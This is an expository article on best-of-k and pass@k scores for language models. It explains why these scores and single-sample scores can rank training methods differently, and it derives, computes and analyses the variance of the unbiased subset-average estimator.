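# The unbiased best-of-k estimator, and why best-of-k and single-sample scores can rank training methods differently

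## Single-sample scores and best-of-k scores

A language model usually writes a different answer each time it is given the same prompt, such as a maths question or the description of a small program. A measure of its ability therefore depends on how many answers are counted. The single-sample score measures how good one answer is on average, while the best-of-k score measures how good the best of k answers is. Researchers use both scores to compare training methods, and the two sometimes rank the methods differently.

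### Answers as random draws

Language models generate text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the sampling software draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that this draw is usually why ChatGPT replies differently to a repeated question.

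A setting called the temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. The model first produces a raw score $f_v$ for each token $v$, and the software converts the scores into probabilities by a rule that *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) sets out:

$$p_T(v) = \frac{\exp(f_v/T)}{\sum_u \exp(f_u/T)}$$

At T = 1 these are the model's own probabilities. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives an equivalent method, which raises each of the model's own probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the likelier one rises to 0.94 at T = 0.5 and falls to 0.67 at T = 2. Low temperatures make answers more alike, and high temperatures make them more varied. At T = 0 the software takes the likeliest token every time, which in theory fixes the answer, although Thinking Machines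 report that answers from commercial services still vary at that setting.

A score therefore describes a model together with its sampling settings. Change the temperature and the same model has a different distribution of answers.

### From an answer to a reward

A grader gives each answer a numerical reward. For code and mathematics, the grader is usually a program. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced OpenAI's code model Codex and HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. A HumanEval answer gets a reward of 1 if it passes all the tests for its problem and 0 otherwise.

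Some graders give partial credit equal to the share of tests passed, so a program that passes six of ten tests scores 0.6. When no program can check the answer, as with a request for advice, researchers often use a reward model, a neural network that scores the text for qualities such as helpfulness. *Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026) uses all three kinds of score. It scores code both by pass or fail and by the share of tests passed, and it scores chat replies with a reward model called ArmoRM.

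The choice of grader matters. A program that passes nine of ten tests is still broken, and Chen and colleagues avoided using the share of tests passed for APPS, another well-known coding benchmark. They noted that the APPS paper had reported this share only to reduce noise, because so few programs passed every test.

### The scores for one prompt and for a benchmark

Fix one prompt, and let $R_1, \dots, R_k$ be the rewards of k answers that the model samples independently. The single-sample score is the expected reward of one answer, $E[R_1]$: the average over endless repetitions. The best-of-k score is the expected value of the highest reward among the k:

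$$B_k = E[\max(R_1, \dots, R_k)]$$

Papers also write $B_k$ as best@k or max@k. When k = 1, the maximum is taken over a single reward, so $B_1$ is the single-sample score. $B_k$ never falls as k grows, because an extra answer can't lower the maximum.

For right-or-wrong tasks the two scores have names of their own, pass@1 and pass@k. Let p be the chance that one answer is correct. The expected value of a reward that is either 1 or 0 is the chance that it is 1, so the single-sample score is p. The maximum of k such rewards is 1 if at least one answer is correct and 0 if all k are wrong, which happens with probability $(1-p)^k$. Hence

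$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

and pass@k is the best-of-k score for 0/1 rewards.

A benchmark score averages these values over all prompts. Chen and colleagues give the one-answer success rates of their 12-billion-parameter Codex model on three HumanEval problems: 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Applying the formula to these rates gives the following.

| Problem | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
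| Add 1 to every element of a list | 0.900 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Sum the odd elements in even positions | 0.170 | 0.845 | 1.000 |
| Decode a string with letters cycled in threes | 0.005 | 0.049 | 0.394 |
| Average | 0.358 | 0.631 | 0.798 |

The formula has to be applied to each problem before averaging. Averaging the success rates first, to 0.358, and then applying the formula would give a pass@10 of 0.988 instead of the true 0.631, because two of the three problems have success rates well below that average. The table also shows that most of the gain from k = 10 to k = 100 comes from a problem that the model solves once in 200 tries, while the easy problem has no room left to improve.

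With graded rewards the best-of-k score has no such short formula, but small cases are easy to work out. Suppose model A's programs always pass 60% of the tests, while model B writes a perfect program 30% of the time and otherwise writes one that passes 20%. Measured by the share of tests passed, A has the better single-sample score, 0.60 against 0.44. With two tries B scores 0.608 and A still scores 0.60, and with five tries B reaches 0.87. The value of k at which one method's best-of-k score overtakes another's is called the crossover, which is 2 in this example. Under pass-or-fail grading there is no crossover, because A never solves a problem and B leads from the first try.

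### What each score is good for

The single-sample score measures the quality of what a user gets when they see only one answer, as with autocomplete. The best-of-k score measures the quality of what a system gets when it can generate k answers and recognise the best one. A programmer with a complete set of tests is close to having such a system.

The condition that the best answer can be recognised matters a great deal. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that knows the unit tests in advance pick from the k samples. The oracle therefore chooses the answer with the same grader that produces the score. In their experiments, Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training, solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one answer per problem and 77.5% when the oracle chose from 100 answers. When they instead chose the answer with the highest average token log-probability,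 which requires no tests, it solved 44.5%. The best-of-k score is an upper limit for any selector choosing from the same k answers, and a real selector may score well below it.

The measure was first used with an imperfect selector. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) built a system that translated pseudocode into C++ programs. It could compile candidate programs and run them on a few public tests, up to a budget of B trials, but it had to submit a single program, which also had to pass hidden tests. They called the share of problems solved "success rate at B". With 100 trials, their best method reached 44.7%, against about 25% for the top candidate alone. The search tried programs in order of decreasing probability, so the candidates were not independent random draws. Chen and colleagues credit this work with pass@k, and the version now in use has k sampled answers per problem.

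The best sampling settings also depend on k, because a larger k allows more failed attempts. For a 679-million-parameter Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, which they attributed to the greater variety of answers at high temperature. *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (2026) argues that this explanation is incomplete. On a single problem with independent draws, pass@k depends only on p and always rises with it, so the best temperature for one answer is also the best for a hundred. The best temperature shifts only when scores are averaged over problems. The paper gives a sufficient condition for this shift: a higher temperature brings a proportional benefit at least as large on problems with lower success rates as on the others. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) finds that mixing several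 temperatures within the k attempts typically adds only a modest gain over a single temperature that suits k. A ranking of training methods at one fixed temperature may therefore partly reflect which method that temperature happens to suit.

### Estimating a score from finitely many answers

All of these scores are expectations, so in practice we estimate them from a finite set of answers. An estimator is a rule for computing such an estimate. Its bias is the difference between its average estimate, over many repetitions of the experiment, and the true score, and it is unbiased if that difference is zero. An estimator's variance measures how widely its estimates scatter around their average, so even an unbiased estimator can be far from the true score in a single experiment.

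For example, suppose p is 0.5, so the true pass@2 is 0.75, and we can sample only two answers. We could score 1 if either answer is correct and 0 otherwise. This estimate is unbiased because it is 1 with probability 0.75, but any single estimate is either 0 or 1, far from 0.75. Alternatively, we could substitute the observed share of correct answers, $\hat p$, for p and compute $1-(1-\hat p)^2$. This gives 0, 0.75 or 1 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. These estimates vary less, with a standard deviation of 0.38 against 0.43, but they average 0.625, which is too low.

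Averaging over the many problems of a benchmark reduces the variance of both rules but does not remove the second rule's bias. For k above 1, the second rule's expected estimate is never too high on any problem, so the biases on different problems cannot cancel. Chen and colleagues reject the first rule for its variance and the second for its bias. For values of k up to 100, they sample n = 200 answers per problem and use an unbiased formula equivalent to averaging the best-of-k score over every group of k answers in the sample.

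### The training methods under comparison

Training usually starts from a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to imitate chosen examples of good answers. For example, OpenAI made Codex-S by fine-tuning Codex on correct standalone functions. Codex-S scored higher than Codex on both kinds of score. The share of HumanEval problems solved with one answer rose from 28.8% to 37.7%, and the share solved within 100 answers rose from 70.2% to 77.5%.

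Reinforcement learning needs no example answers, because the model writes its own and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced, a program checks each answer. *Tulu 3* gave a fixed reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and used a penalty to keep the model from drifting too far from its checkpoint at the start of this stage. Leaving the penalty aside, training maximises the expected reward of one sampled answer, which is the single-sample score multiplied by a constant. The objective does not include the best of several answers.

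*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for this kind of training. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are correct, each correct one gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and the update makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight get the same reward, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, so GRPO does not exactly optimize the plain average reward. It still weights each answer by its own reward relative to the group's,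 with no bonus for being different from the others.

Published results sometimes combine the two kinds of score. *Tulu 3* reports pass@10 on HumanEval and plain accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and includes both in one average in its main results table. RLVR raised the 8-billion-parameter model's GSM8K accuracy from 84.3 to 87.6 but left its HumanEval pass@10 unchanged at 83.9. This difference cannot be attributed to k, because the RLVR prompts included GSM8K problems but no coding benchmark. Still, a reader who saw only the combined average would not know that it mixes two kinds of measurement.

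Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO and with their own method, Vector Policy Optimization (VPO), which rewards the model for sets of answers that do well in different ways. On 279 competitive-programming problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench, the GRPO model had the higher pass@1, but the VPO model overtook it as k grew. When they scored answers by the share of tests passed instead, the VPO model did better at every k. They trained one model per method and estimated every score from a pool of 30 answers per problem.

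## How the estimator is computed from a pool of samples

The unbiased best-of-k estimator is the average, over all groups of k answers in the pool, of the highest reward in each group. A pool of 30 answers, the size Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues used, contains 142,506 different groups of five, though at most six of them can be chosen without any two sharing an answer. We can compute the average without listing the groups by sorting the answers by reward and calculating how many groups each answer is the best in.

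### Counting the subsets

The binomial coefficient $\binom{n}{k} = n!/(k!\,(n-k)!)$ is the number of ways to choose k items from n. We sort the n rewards in ascending order, so that $r_{(1)} \le r_{(2)} \le \dots \le r_{(n)}$. The reward at rank i, $r_{(i)}$, is the i-th order statistic of the pool. We assume for now that no two rewards are equal.

The answer at rank i is the best in a subset when the subset contains it and the other k − 1 members all rank below it. There are i − 1 answers below it, so it is the best in exactly $\binom{i-1}{k-1}$ subsets. For i below k this number is zero, because too few answers rank below it to fill the subset. Adding up the highest rewards of all the subsets and dividing by the number of subsets gives the estimate:

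$$\hat B_k = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}\, r_{(i)}$$

The fraction in front of each reward is its weight. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the weight as the probability that the answer with that reward is the best in a randomly chosen subset of k answers.

The weights sum to 1 because every subset has exactly one best answer. If we count the subsets by their best answer, we must get all of them:

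$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{i-1}{k-1} = \binom{n}{k}$$

This is the hockey-stick identity, and OpenAI points out in a post on the mathematics of best-of-n sampling that the estimator's weights provide a proof of it. By the same count, the combined weight of the lowest j answers is $\binom{j}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, the share of subsets that lie entirely among them.

The top answer appears in a fraction k/n of the subsets and is the best in each of those, so its weight is k/n. When k = 1, every answer has weight 1/n and the estimate is the average reward. When k = n, the only subset is the whole pool, so the estimate is the highest reward in the pool.

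### A worked example

Suppose a model's five answers to a prompt have rewards 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The table gives the weight of each reward and the resulting estimate.

| k | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.86 |
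| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |

For k = 2 we can check the result by listing all ten pairs.

| Higher reward | Pairs | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (0.1, 0.2) | 1 |
| 0.4 | (0.1, 0.4), (0.2, 0.4) | 2 |
| 0.7 | (0.1, 0.7), (0.2, 0.7), (0.4, 0.7) | 3 |
| 0.9 | (0.1, 0.9), (0.2, 0.9), (0.4, 0.9), (0.7, 0.9) | 4 |

The ten higher rewards add up to 0.2 + 0.8 + 2.1 + 3.6 = 6.7, and their average is 0.67.

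The weights depend only on n and k, so the best of k has the same average rank, k(n + 1)/(k + 1), whatever the rewards are. For the better of two answers from a pool of five, the second row of weights gives an average rank of 2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.3 + 5 × 0.4 = 4. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-$N$* (2026) uses this fact to make prompts with different reward scales comparable. It replaces each reward by its rank divided by n + 1, so the best of k averages exactly k/(k + 1) for any pool size, provided there are no ties.

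### Ties

Ties are common, since a grader that counts passed tests can give only a few different scores. They don't change the formula. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-$N$* describes tied rewards as "simply equal entries of the sorted list". If two answers both have reward 0.7, we can put either one first. The order affects which one we credit as the best in a subset where they tie for the highest reward, but that reward is 0.7 either way.

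For the pool 0.2, 0.7, 0.7, 0.9 with k = 2, the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, so the estimate is (0.7 + 1.4 + 2.7)/6 = 0.8. Of the six possible pairs, three have a highest reward of 0.7 and three have 0.9, so the average over pairs is also 0.8.

Ties matter when the ranks are used as scores. If tied answers share their average rank, ties can only lower the expected score of the best of k. If all n answers are tied, each has the middle rank, and the rank-based score is 1/2 for every k instead of k/(k + 1).

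### Why the estimate is unbiased

Suppose that the n answers are independent draws from the same model, for the same prompt and with the same sampling settings. Before looking at any rewards, pick k positions in the order of sampling, say the second, fifth and ninth answers. Those answers are k independent draws, just like k new ones, so their highest reward has expected value $B_k$, the true best-of-k score. The same is true of every other choice of k positions. The expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, so, writing S for a set of k positions,

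$$E[\hat B_k] = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{k}} \sum_{|S|=k} E\left[\max_{i \in S} R_i\right] = B_k$$

This last rule holds even when the terms depend on each other. The subsets share many answers, which affects the variance of the estimate but not its mean. Sorting introduces no bias either, because the sorted formula and the average over subsets give the same number for every pool. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) calls the subset average "obviously unbiased" and proves it in one line.

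The proof assumes that the pool size does not depend on the rewards. Suppose a model answers correctly half the time, and we sample a second answer only if the first is wrong. The observed share of correct answers is then 1 with probability 1/2, 0.5 with probability 1/4 and 0 with probability 1/4. Its mean is 0.625, although the true pass@1 is 0.5. An evaluation that stops early on solved problems to save money needs a different estimator.

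The answers in a pool may also not be independent. In Vector Policy Optimization, the method of Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, the model writes three answers in sequence in a single output, called a chain, and can see its earlier answers as it writes the later ones. A pool of 30 answers therefore consists of 10 chains. The paper's best-of-k tables use subsets drawn from all 30 answers, regardless of chain. With k = 3 there are 4,060 subsets, and in 3,240 of them the three answers come from three different chains. Only 10 subsets are complete chains, which is what a user would get from running the model once. The estimate is still unbiased for the expected best of three answers picked at random from ten new chains, but this differs from both the expected best of three independent answers and the expected best answer in one chain.

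For their scaling plots, the same researchers kept the chains whole. At k = 6, for example, they took the best reward from each chain, then averaged the higher reward in each pair over all pairs of chains. Because the chains are independent, this is the ordinary estimator with a pool of ten chains and groups of two. It gives an unbiased estimate of the expected best reward from two new chains.

The pool must also contain at least k answers. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, show that no cleverer formula can avoid this requirement for right-or-wrong tasks. If c of the n answers are correct, and g(c) is any estimate based on that count, its expected value is

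$$\sum_{c=0}^{n} g(c)\binom{n}{c}p^c(1-p)^{n-c}$$

where p is the chance that one answer is correct. This is a polynomial in p of degree at most n. The true pass@k, $1-(1-p)^k$, is a polynomial of degree k. If k is larger than n, the two cannot agree for every p. We can still guess pass@100 from 50 answers, but only with a biased estimate or extra assumptions.

### Right-or-wrong rewards

When rewards are 0 or 1, the formula becomes much shorter. If c answers are correct, the sorted pool has n − c zeros followed by c ones. Only the ones contribute, so the estimate is their combined weight. The lowest n − c answers have combined weight $\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, and the ones have the rest:

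$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of subsets in which every answer is wrong. With n = 10, c = 2 and k = 5, there are 252 subsets, and 56 of them contain only wrong answers. The estimate is 1 − 56/252 = 0.778.

If fewer than k answers are wrong, every subset of k answers contains a correct one, so the estimate is 1. For example, 6 correct answers out of 10 give an estimate of 1 at k = 5, although a model that is right 60% of the time has a true pass@5 of 0.990. The estimator can be too high for one pool and still be unbiased, because its errors average out over many pools.

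Chen and colleagues proved unbiasedness for this case in a different way. The number of correct answers c has a binomial distribution, so they averaged the fraction over all possible values of c. The key step is the identity

$$\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\binom{n}{c} = \binom{n-k}{c}$$

which holds because both $\binom{n}{c}\binom{n-c}{k}$ and $\binom{n}{k}\binom{n-k}{c}$ count the ways to pick c correct answers and k wrong ones from n. After this substitution, the expected value of the fraction is

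$$(1-p)^k\sum_{c=0}^{n-k}\binom{n-k}{c}p^c(1-p)^{n-k-c} = (1-p)^k$$

because the sum adds up all the probabilities of a binomial distribution with n − k draws. The estimate therefore has expected value $1-(1-p)^k$. The proof is longer than the one by symmetry and covers only 0/1 rewards, but it confirms the result by direct calculation.

We can also recover the general formula from the 0/1 formula. Suppose an answer counts as correct when its reward is above a threshold t. Then pass@k is the probability that the best of k answers has a reward above t. If rewards are never negative, the best-of-k score is the area under the curve of pass@k against t. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* calls this the layer-cake identity. When rewards run from 0 to 1, the area is also the average of pass@k over all thresholds in that range. The identity holds for the estimates too. In the pool 0.1, 0.2,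 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 with k = 2, the estimated pass@2 is 1 for thresholds below 0.2, 0.9 between 0.2 and 0.4, 0.7 between 0.4 and 0.7, and 0.4 between 0.7 and 0.9. The area is 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.67, as before.

### Computing it without huge numbers

Chen and colleagues warn that direct calculation of the 0/1 formula produces very large numbers and unstable results. With their pool of 200 answers and k = 100, the denominator is about 9 × 10⁵⁸. Most of the factors in the fraction cancel, however, and what remains is a product of c modest numbers:

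$$\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} = \prod_{i=n-c+1}^{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{i}\right)$$

For n = 10, c = 2 and k = 5 this is (1 − 5/9)(1 − 5/10) = 0.222. In pseudocode:

```
pass_at_k(n, c, k):
    q = 1
    for i from n - c + 1 to n:
        q = q * (1 - k / i)
    return 1 - q
```

If fewer than k answers are wrong, one of the factors is zero and the function correctly returns 1. If no answer is correct, the loop does nothing and the function returns 0.

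For graded rewards, Walder and Karkhanis cancel factors in the same way and write each weight as a product:

$$\frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}} = \frac{k}{n-k+1}\prod_{j=1}^{k-1}\frac{i-j}{n-j+1}$$

Ruixu Zhou of Tsinghua University corrected errors in this and two other equations, so anyone who copied the formula from an early version should check it. In a correct version, the weights sum to 1, and the estimator returns the average reward when k = 1 and the highest reward when k = n.

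We can save more work by computing each weight from the one ranked just above it. The top weight is k/n, and the weight at rank i − 1 is the weight at rank i multiplied by (i − k)/(i − 1).

```
best_of_k(rewards, k):
    r = rewards sorted upward, numbered 1 to n
    w = k / n
    total = 0
    for i from n down to k:
        total = total + w * r[i]
        if i > k:
            w = w * (i - k) / (i - 1)
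    return total
```

With n = 5 and k = 2, the weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, matching the table. Starting at the top is safer than starting at the bottom, because the smallest nonzero weight is $1/\binom{n}{k}$, which is too small for ordinary floating-point arithmetic when n = 2,000 and k = 1,000. A program that started there would round it to zero, and every later weight would then be zero too. If the program starts at the top, the rounding affects only weights too small to matter.

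The sort takes on the order of n log n steps and is done once per prompt. Each value of k then takes at most n multiplications and additions. For a pool of 200, the estimates for all values of k from 1 to 200 use 20,100 weights in total, which is trivial work compared with generating a single answer. The Python function that Walder and Karkhanis publish is slower because it computes every weight from a separate product of factors, but they note that the weights could be computed in sequence instead.

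### Averaging over prompts

The calculation so far is for one prompt. For a benchmark, we compute the estimate separately for each prompt and average the results. The expected value of this average is the benchmark's true best-of-k score, because the estimate for each prompt is unbiased.

The order matters for the same reason as with the true scores. If we combined the samples from all prompts into one pool, a correct answer to an easy prompt would make up for the lack of a correct answer to a hard one.

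Pools of different sizes cause no bias as long as each has at least k answers and we chose the sizes in advance. However, leaving out answers that break off or have the wrong format raises the score by ignoring failed attempts. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues gave missing and unreadable answers a reward of zero and kept them in the pool.

The scale of the rewards also affects the final average. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to shorten proofs written in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. It reports both the length of the shortest proof among k attempts and the largest percentage reduction. These measures contain the same information for a single proof, but averaged over many proofs they can rank two methods differently at the same k, because long proofs dominate an average of lengths. Suppose the original proofs have 1,000 and 100 tokens.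 A method that halves the long proof and leaves the short one alone gives an average length of 300 and an average reduction of 25%. A method that instead cuts only the short proof, to 20 tokens, gives an average length of 510 and an average reduction of 40%. A report of best-of-k scores should therefore say exactly what the reward is.

### Ranking by a proxy and averaging the true reward

The estimates so far assume oracle selection. A real system often chooses with a score that is easier to compute, such as a reward model's output, while its developers care about a measure that is harder to obtain, such as a careful human's judgement. OpenAI calls the first the proxy objective and the second the true objective.

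The same weights estimate how well such a system does. We sort the answers by proxy score and let $t_{(i)}$ be the true reward of the answer at rank i in that order. The answer at rank i is the one the system would choose from $\binom{i-1}{k-1}$ of the subsets, so the estimate is

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}\,t_{(i)}$$

By the same symmetry argument, this is an unbiased estimate of the average true reward of the answer with the highest proxy score among k new ones. OpenAI recommends it over repeating the selection many times with new samples, because it uses samples more efficiently and the same samples can be reused for different values of k.

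Unlike the ordinary estimate, this one can fall as k grows. Suppose the proxy ranks the five true rewards from the earlier example, from worst to best, as 0.2, 0.1, 0.7, 0.9, 0.4. The estimates for k = 1 to 5 are then 0.46, 0.58, 0.58, 0.50 and 0.40. The proxy ranks the two worst answers lowest, which helps when k is small. But it ranks a mediocre answer above the two best ones, and that answer is more likely to be among the candidates when k is larger.

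When two answers with the same proxy score have different true rewards, their order in the sorted list changes the estimate. If the system breaks ties at random, the estimator should replace each tied answer's true reward with the average true reward of the tied answers.

### The worst of k, and all k correct

Some applications depend on the worst answer, as when a company wants to know how badly a model may do in k conversations. By reversing the count, we find that the answer at rank i is the worst in $\binom{n-i}{k-1}$ subsets, since the other k − 1 members must all rank above it. The estimate is

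$$\frac{1}{\binom{n}{k}}\sum_{i=1}^{n-k+1} r_{(i)}\binom{n-i}{k-1}$$

For the five example rewards and k = 2, the weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, from the lowest reward to the highest, and the estimated average for the worse answer of a pair is 0.25. This agrees with the earlier results, because the better answer averages 0.67 and the two averages add up to 0.92, twice the average reward of 0.46.

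Parmas, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Order-Grad*, give a formula that covers every rank within the subset. The answer at rank i in the pool is the j-th lowest in a subset if j − 1 members rank below it and k − j rank above it, so its weight is

$$\frac{\binom{i-1}{j-1}\binom{n-i}{k-j}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Setting j = k gives the best of k, and j = 1 gives the worst. Values in between give other summaries, such as the median of three answers, which is 0.43 in the example.

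When lower values are better, best-of-k takes the lowest of the k values. Gu and colleagues estimate the length of the shortest proof among k attempts by negating every length, applying the best-of-k formula, and negating the result. They assign the original proof's length to any attempt that fails or makes the proof longer.

For 0/1 rewards, the worst of k answers has reward 1 only if all k are correct. Of the $\binom{n}{k}$ subsets, $\binom{c}{k}$ contain only correct answers, so the worst-of-k estimate becomes

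$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

This is an unbiased estimate of $p^k$, the chance that k independent answers are all correct. It can be much lower than pass@k. If 8 of 10 answers are correct, the estimated pass@5 is 1, while the estimated chance that all five are correct is 56/252 = 0.222. Pass@5 is relevant to a programmer who can test five candidate programs and keep one that works, while the chance that all five are correct is more relevant to someone who runs the same automated task every working day with nobody checking the output.

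### Where the formula comes from

Averaging over subsets is much older than language models. Statisticians call such an average a U-statistic, and Walder and Karkhanis take their analysis of its variance from Wassily Hoeffding's 1948 work. Parmas and colleagues likewise describe the rank probabilities as a standard result about random samples from a finite population. Several recent papers have set out the forms of the estimator now in use, but none of them invented it.

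Tang and colleagues gave the sorted formula for graded scores in 2020, for a different purpose. Researchers often train a model many times with randomly chosen settings, such as the learning rate, and keep the version that does best on validation data. In 2019, Dodge and colleagues proposed that papers report the expected best score as a function of the number of runs, and estimated it with a plug-in formula. Tang and colleagues proved that this estimate is too low on average and offered the subset average as an unbiased replacement. Each "sample" in their paper is an entire training run rather than an answer, but the math is the same.

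Chen and colleagues introduced the 0/1 form for code generation in 2021. The proxy-ranked form dates from the same year, and OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of its paper on WebGPT, a model that answers questions using a web browser, for the formal derivation. If the proxy and the true reward are the same, the proxy-ranked form reduces to the formula of Tang and colleagues.

In 2025, Walder and Karkhanis derived both the 0/1 and graded cases from the same average over subsets, as a step towards training models directly for best-of-k performance. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues used the graded formula for evaluation in 2026 and wrote it with the rewards sorted from highest to lowest.

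The papers use conflicting symbols, as the following table shows.

| Source | Pool size | Subset size | How the formula orders the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | B | n | Upward by score |
| Chen and colleagues | n | k | No sorting; counts correct answers |
| OpenAI (WebGPT) | N | n | Upward by proxy score |
| Walder and Karkhanis | n | k | Upward by reward |
| Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues | N | k | Downward by reward |
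| Parmas and colleagues | N | k | Upward by reward |
| *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* | K | k | Upward by reward |
| *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-$N$* | M | N | Upward by reward |

The letter n is the most likely source of mistakes, since it means the pool size in some papers and the subset size in others, as does N. The sorting order changes the formula for the weights but not the weight each answer receives. In a pool of n answers, the answer at rank i from the top has rank n + 1 − i from the bottom, so substituting that rank for i in $\binom{i-1}{k-1}$ gives $\binom{n-i}{k-1}$, the weight that Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues use. The same expression gives the worst-of-k weights when rewards are sorted from lowest to highest, so code that combines one paper's weights with the opposite sorting order from another will report the worst-of-k score as the best-of-k score.

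## Proofs that averaging over all subsets beats drawing fixed ones

Scoring one group of exactly k answers gives a noisy but unbiased estimate, as Chen and colleagues confirm in an appendix. The plug-in estimate, $1-(1-\hat p)^k$, where $\hat p$ is the share of correct answers in the pool, is biased. People often mistakenly call both estimates biased.

The same appendix correctly describes the plug-in estimate as drawing k samples "with replacement", though readers can easily apply the phrase to the wrong estimate. The plug-in estimate uses $(1-\hat p)^k$, the chance that all k draws are wrong when we return each answer to the pool before drawing the next. The average over all subsets uses the chance that all k are wrong when we don't return the answers.

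### Averaging removes the luck of the order

Suppose we have sampled n answers but score only the first k, and let M be their highest reward. Now suppose we see the sorted list of all n rewards without knowing which answers came first. Independent draws from one model are equally likely to arrive in any order, so the first k answers could be any of the $\binom{n}{k}$ subsets with equal probability. Given the sorted list, the expected value of M is therefore the average over all subsets:

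$$E[M \mid \text{sorted pool}] = \hat B_k$$

Parmas and colleagues define their estimate in this way, as the expected value for a random subset of a fixed batch. The law of total variance then splits the variance of M into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(M) = \mathrm{Var}(\hat B_k) + E[\mathrm{Var}(M \mid \text{sorted pool})]$$

The last term is the variance due to which answers came first, which carries no information about the model. It cannot be negative, so averaging over all subsets cannot raise the variance. Statisticians call this averaging Rao–Blackwellization. The two variances are equal only if k = n or the model's reward never varies.

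The argument covers every estimate based on a fixed choice of groups. If we score answers 1 to 5 and answers 6 to 10 separately and average the two results, the expected value of that average given the sorted pool is again $\hat B_k$, so its variance is at least as high as that of the average over all subsets. The same reasoning works for the average absolute error, or any other convex penalty. It does not work for the chance of ranking two models in the wrong order, which is not an average of a convex penalty. An estimator with less variance will usually rank models better, but this proof does not guarantee it.

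### How much variance remains

A pool of ten answers contains 252 subsets of five, but these overlap heavily and are far from 252 independent trials. Ferguson (2005), in *U-Statistics*, derives the remaining variance by counting the overlaps. Let $\sigma_c^2$ be the covariance between the highest rewards of two subsets that share exactly c answers. Then $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the one-subset estimate, and

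$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat B_k) = \sum_{c=1}^{k}\frac{\binom{k}{c}\binom{n-k}{k-c}}{\binom{n}{k}}\,\sigma_c^2$$

The fraction is the chance that a random subset shares c answers with a given one.

For right-or-wrong tasks we can write the covariances down directly. Two subsets that share c answers contain 2k − c different answers between them, so both fail with probability $(1-p)^{2k-c}$. If they were independent, both would fail with probability $(1-p)^{2k}$. The covariance is the difference:

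$$\sigma_c^2 = (1-p)^{2k-c} - (1-p)^{2k}$$

With p = 0.2, n = 10 and k = 5, the true pass@5 is 0.672. The table compares one five-sample subset with each of the 252 possible subsets, including itself.

| Answers shared | Number of subsets | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 25 | 0.027 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.060 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.102 |
| 4 | 25 | 0.155 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.220 |

The weighted average of the covariances is 0.083, which is the variance of the unbiased estimator. A single group of five has a variance of 0.220, and the average of two separate groups has a variance of 0.110. The second group requires five more answers, but averaging over all 252 groups reuses the same ten. The standard deviation falls from 0.47 with one group to 0.33 with two and 0.29 with all 252, so most of the improvement in this case comes from the extra answers.

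There is also a general bound:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat B_k) \le \frac{k}{n}\,\sigma_k^2$$

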